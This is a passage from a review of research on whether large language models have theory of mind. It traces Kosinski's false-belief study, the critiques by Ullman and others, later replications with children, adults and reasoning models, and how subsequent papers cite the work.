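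Hu and Frank's work on task demands gives Kosinski's general point broader support. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in four domains, one of which was the reflection problems. They gave the models number patterns in the same two formats as the reflection problems. For word prediction and grammar, they either asked the model a question about the text, which is the harder method, or read its probabilities directly.

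The harder method hurt smaller models more than larger ones, and this difference was statistically reliable in every domain except the reflection problems. In one model tested at ten points during training, the easier method also revealed abilities earlier.

Hu and Frank did not test theory of mind, but their finding supports Kosinski's warning about reading too much into a failure. It also gives a reason to doubt that the ability emerged when his scores suggest, because his format may have been hardest for the small models that scored zero. The finding doesn't explain the transparent-container results very well. If side difficulties hurt weaker models most, GPT-4 should have done better than GPT-3.5 on those stories, but the two scored about the same until the text supplied the missing step.

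Kosinski said little in direct reply to Ullman's argument that the process behind an answer matters, but he did discuss the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined an English speaker who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Kosinski accepted that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but thought the person was more like a single neuron than a whole network.

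Kosinski asked readers to imagine a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny room of this kind does the work of each neuron. He would credit that brain with understanding and theory of mind, although none of the operators in the rooms has either. If you build such a brain up from one neuron, theory of mind has to appear at some point. He left readers to decide whether today's LLMs have reached that point. The argument shows only that a network could have theory of mind, so someone who accepts every step can still agree with Ullman about GPT-4.

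### The two versions against Frank's criteria

The clearest improvement is in the control conditions. The February 2023 test had no true-belief stories, while the published one has 120, along with their reversed versions. None of these is a false-photograph task, the control Frank gave as his example, so a model that is just good at tracking outdated information could pass all of them.

Both versions of the test have the dozens of items that Frank wanted. The revised test has a slightly narrower range of prompts, since each story now has one sentence about the character's belief instead of two. Kosinski also scored the first word of the model's completion rather than a large sample of answers, although the probabilities he reports for his two example stories are mostly close to 0 or 100%.

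The stories were new when his assistants wrote them, as Frank asked. But Kosinski put the originals online in February 2023, so recent models may have trained on them.

Frank also wanted an argument that the measure reflects the ability. The published version does better on this than the first, because its controls rule out the possibility that GPT-4 simply went by the label or assumed that the character is always wrong. That strengthens the case that GPT-4 was using what the stories said about the characters, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 reaches its answers as a child does.

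### The 2025 letter in PNAS

In July 2025, PNAS published *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) that criticised the study. They drew on animal research, where a rule called Morgan's Canon recommends explaining behaviour by simpler mental processes where possible. They acknowledged that the rule may lack justification, but they wanted Kosinski to rule out more alternative explanations, such as learning by association. They also thought that a claim of theory of mind should rest on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

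Their boldest claim was that newer models had improved so suddenly that developers had probably trained or engineered them to solve such tasks. They offered no direct evidence, and Kosinski's scoring can make steady progress look sudden. If a model gets each answer right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 right in about 19% of tasks. At 98% per answer, it will get all 16 right in about 72%. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that misreads one control will probably misread its reverse, but steady progress could still explain the jump from 20% to 75%.

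Pang and colleagues proposed making the container transparent, and suggested that a model that still inferred a false belief had probably been trained for the task. They did not mention that Ullman, Shapira and colleagues, and Pi and colleagues had already tried this, or that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had mostly failed. A failure also would not indicate deliberate training, because a model that had only read many published false-belief stories might make the same mistake, as Ullman had suggested in 2023.

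Kosinski's critics had a stronger case when they asked for tasks with "radically different patterns", not just new details. His 40 tasks vary in characters and settings but have only two basic plots.

Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply, though his article had already dealt with part of the objection. He wrote that exposure to similar stories was inevitable and central to his argument, because he expected LLMs to acquire theory of mind from stories about people with false beliefs, much as children seem to. He added that a model that had memorised such stories would still need something like theory of mind to adapt the answers to his controls. However, every task uses the same three kinds of control, so a model might have learned a separate rule for each, such as that people know what they have just been told. Tasks with unfamiliar plots would be a better test of whether it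 had.

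## Research programs, replications and standards that followed

Other groups had already been giving LLMs broader theory-of-mind tests for two years when Pang and colleagues asked in 2025 for tasks with radically different patterns. Several of these groups called their work machine psychology, a name Hagendorff had proposed in March 2023, a month after Kosinski's first preprint.

### Hagendorff's proposal and its 2024 rewrite

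Kosinski's study was one of several examples in Hagendorff's paper. In others, researchers had given LLMs a creativity test, a Big Five personality questionnaire or a questionnaire that scores narcissism and psychopathy.

Hagendorff also criticised the studies he had collected. Many copied items word for word from psychology articles that were probably in the models' training data, and several relied on a small or haphazard set of prompts. He asked researchers to write new items, test many variations of each, and guard against known biases such as GPT-3's tendency to favour whatever comes last in a prompt. An experiment on an LLM may take only minutes, so a researcher can easily keep rewording a prompt until the desired result appears. Citing Ullman, Hagendorff therefore wanted researchers to publish at least their code and data.

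Kosinski's February test already met most of these rules. It most needed a control condition, such as a true-belief story, but the rules did not require one.

Hagendorff also drew a stronger conclusion from the result than Kosinski had. He argued that if a model trained only on language can solve theory-of-mind tasks, the same ability in people must be grounded in language. That doesn't follow, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Hagendorff had just written that LLMs and people respond to a task through different mechanisms.

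In August 2024 he and seven co-authors rewrote the paper. According to *New Publication* (2024), a notice from IRIS3D, the research group he leads in Stuttgart, the idea had gained momentum and the new team included researchers from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Technical University of Munich. Binz and Schulz were among them.

The team was less interested in scores than in what a model's behaviour shows about how it works. They distrusted personality questionnaires, which the 2023 version had included, because a model's answers change so much with the prompt. They also added the missing rule about controls, which is that researchers should work out how a model would behave with and without an ability, then rule out other explanations for the behaviour they see. The team also warned against reading too much into failures, since people who can do arithmetic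 still make mistakes on easy sums.

Kosinski and Ullman had disagreed on these points, but within 18 months the paper that named the field no longer cited Kosinski's theory-of-mind preprint. The rewritten version cites Sap and colleagues on GPT-3's early failures, Strachan and colleagues among others on the success of later models, and Ullman on altered stories. Its reference list still includes the study of reasoning errors that Kosinski wrote with Hagendorff and Fabi.

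### Reruns and new tests

Ullman and the teams that built on his alterations reran Kosinski's own stories, and most of these researchers doubted Kosinski's conclusion. Three larger studies tested the same idea with material other than the original 40 tasks.

In spring 2023, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 language models with 73 children aged 7 to 10 at two schools in the Netherlands (*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2023). The younger children read false-belief stories and the Strange Stories, in which a character lies, jokes or speaks sarcastically and the reader has to explain why. The older children judged statements about nested beliefs, such as what one character thought another believed.

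The team gave the models the false-belief test and the Strange Stories in three forms: the published story, a light rewording with new names and objects, and an entirely new scenario. They likened the light rewording to what Kosinski had done. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the children when the scenario was new and the question was what one character thinks another believes. On the Strange Stories, rewriting made almost no difference to the larger models' scores.

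GPT-4 scored well above the children overall. No model reached the children's level without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that this training rewards a model for considering the other person's perspective, much as children learn to do so because other people reward cooperation. That would help explain the jump in scores between two versions of GPT-3 in Kosinski's tests, though the test format may also have understated the untuned models' abilities.

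The two studies got different results for one model, davinci-003 (which Kosinski called GPT-3.5 and the Dutch team called GPT-3). It had solved about 90% of Kosinski's original tasks but did poorly on the Dutch team's false-belief stories. The Dutch team thought this was probably because Kosinski had asked the model to complete a sentence, while they had asked it open questions. Hu and Frank's later findings about harder and easier question formats make that explanation plausible.

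The format was also hard for the children, who had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them. The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the simplest false-belief stories. Unlike Kosinski, van Duijn and colleagues had given models and children the same questions, but a model could outscore these children without scoring very high.

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with adults. They gave each model five tests, 15 times each, and recruited 1,907 people across all their experiments. The people and all three models got almost everything right on false-belief stories, so this kind of task no longer distinguished models from people. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories.

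GPT-4 did worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. When asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it got every story right.

Llama 2 outscored people on the original faux pas test, where the correct answer is always that the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly, but Llama 2 answered much as it did when the story gave no clue. Kosinski's February test had the same weakness as the original faux pas test, because the same kind of answer was always correct.

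Some of these checks were added during peer review. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer objected that the new false-belief stories followed the old formula and that a model with a fixed bias could pass the faux pas test. Another asked for an open model to be included, because OpenAI could change ChatGPT at any time. Strachan and colleagues, whose first submission had covered only GPT models, added Llama 2, the new faux pas stories and a test of Ullman's variants.

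They gave people Ullman's four variants of the cat story, adapted to three stories, with about 50 people for each item. The models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the variants. They told the reviewers that people struggled when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, as with the transparent containers and the object in plain view. People did better when the character knew the truth before returning, as when he had moved the object himself or someone had told him about the move.

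The third study, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can track what one person thinks about another's mental state. The researchers wrote seven stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about facts and ten about mental states nested two to six levels deep ("I think you believe" has two levels). They collected 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, each of whom judged only one statement, so nobody could improve with practice. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them at six levels, while Google's Flan-PaLM came close to the adults' performance.

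Like Kosinski, Street and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. This method has become harder to use on new commercial models. Most of the team worked at Google, but they could not test Google's Gemini model because its interface did not provide the probabilities. The article appeared in January 2026 with results for GPT-4 and older models.

### Reasoning models

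In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) repeated the 2023 Dutch tests on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. These are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The models scored almost perfectly. On the false-belief stories, the only error came from Grok, which confused what two characters knew. GPT-5 made one partial mistake in the whole set.

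De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight variants, in case the models had trained on the originals. With reasoning on, Claude answered five of the seven perfectly. With reasoning off, it made more mistakes but sometimes corrected itself when asked to explain an answer.

All the models failed the other two stories, in which the containers are transparent or the object sits on top of them, though GPT-5 got partial credit on one. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude noted that Adu did not know about the move, called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. It did not account for the fact that he would see the flower when he came in.

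De Haan and colleagues think such stories are hard for a model because it can't picture the scene. Claude's comment fits Ullman's explanation at least as well, since Claude recognised a familiar plot and gave the usual answer. The models also appear to have handled a counterpart of his transparent bag, so transparency alone is unlikely to be the problem. But people failed the same two kinds of story in the experiment by Strachan and colleagues, so these stories are poor evidence that the models lack something people have. With one new story per variant, they also can't show how often the models fail.

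A larger set of results points to a different weakness. De Haan and colleagues reproduced scores from a 2025 study of somewhat older models on a reworded version of ToMi, the question set that had defeated GPT-3 in 2022:

| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
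| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

OpenAI's o1-preview got every false-belief question right and almost two-thirds of the true-belief questions wrong. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini improved on false beliefs and got worse on true ones, though the full o1 model improved on true beliefs. A bias toward treating characters as mistaken would produce scores like those of o1-preview. A test without true-belief stories, like Kosinski's first version, would have put o1-preview far ahead of GPT-4o, but on all the questions together it led by 68% to 59.5%.

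### Matching answers and matching methods

The 2023 proposals were mostly about how to build a fair test. In 2025 Hu and colleagues argued that researchers also disagreed about what it means to "have" theory of mind. One question is whether a model shown a person's action infers the same mental state that people would, and another is whether it uses the same procedure to infer it.

Even more narrowly, someone might mean that the model uses the same procedure as people, and that this procedure infers beliefs and desires from actions using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. A model could meet the first standard without meeting the other two.

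On this account, most of the favourable studies, including Kosinski's, show that models give the same answers as people, while Ullman and others used altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently, so both sides could be right. This also explains why higher scores on the usual tests would not have changed Ullman's mind, since his earlier rule was to judge the process behind an answer.

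The division is less clear in practice, because an altered story also tests answers. It shows a difference in method only if people and models respond to it differently.

Hu and colleagues doubted that more benchmarks would settle the matter, but researchers have continued to build them. *CogToM* (2026) includes seven kinds of task on intentions, five on knowledge and two on perception, several of them based on published psychology experiments. This range partly meets what Pang and colleagues wanted, since a model can't pass by learning two plots, but the benchmark still measures only the model's answers.

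### How later papers cite Kosinski

Kosinski's study has become a standard way to introduce the debate, usually followed by Ullman's rebuttal. Hu and colleagues call it a "now well-known study" and discuss it first among the positive claims. Street and colleagues use it as an example of success on human tests, then turn to Ullman's challenge. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) describes Kosinski's 40 tasks, then Ullman's altered stories.

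Van Duijn and colleagues wrote that they were adding to a tradition of adapting standard psychological tests for LLMs, and listed Kosinski's preprint as the first example, followed by Ullman's. De Haan and colleagues describe his claim as an early, optimistic one and say that criticism of it led to more comprehensive benchmarks.

Strachan and colleagues cite Kosinski only alongside other studies that had given LLMs theory-of-mind tests. They cite Hagendorff, and Binz and Schulz, for the idea of studying LLMs with the methods of experimental psychology. At a reviewer's request, they added a citation to *Machine behaviour*, a paper from 2019, before LLMs became prominent, in which Iyad Rahwan and colleagues called for studying AI systems with the methods of behavioural science. Melanie Mitchell took the framing of her 2025 keynote from Frank.

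The reviews and replies do, though, contain links to Kosinski's work that a citation count would miss. The same reviewer mentions the speculation since his preprint and says it is "refreshing to see a more systematic attempt at this important question". Strachan and colleagues defended their use of established tests to another reviewer by pointing to recent claims based on "single tests or even single items". They named nobody, but Kosinski's preprint, which used two kinds of false-belief story, is the sort of study they were trying to improve on.

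A citation count would also include papers that repeat a figure without much scrutiny. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) cites Kosinski for GPT-4's "approximately 75% accuracy on standard false belief tasks". But Kosinski's tasks were new, not standard, and 75% is the share of tasks on which GPT-4 got all 16 answers right, so its accuracy on individual questions must have been higher. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026) lists Kosinski's article in its references, along with Ullman's paper, the one by Shapira and colleagues, and the critical letter in PNAS. Each of these works gains one citation, whether it is cited in agreement or disagreement.

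Citations also cannot show that a team would have done something else if Kosinski had not published. Strachan and colleagues began testing GPT-4 in April 2023, and Street and colleagues ran their main survey of people the same month. Kosinski's preprint had appeared in February, so it could have prompted them, but the releases of ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 in March also gave psychologists an obvious reason to start testing.
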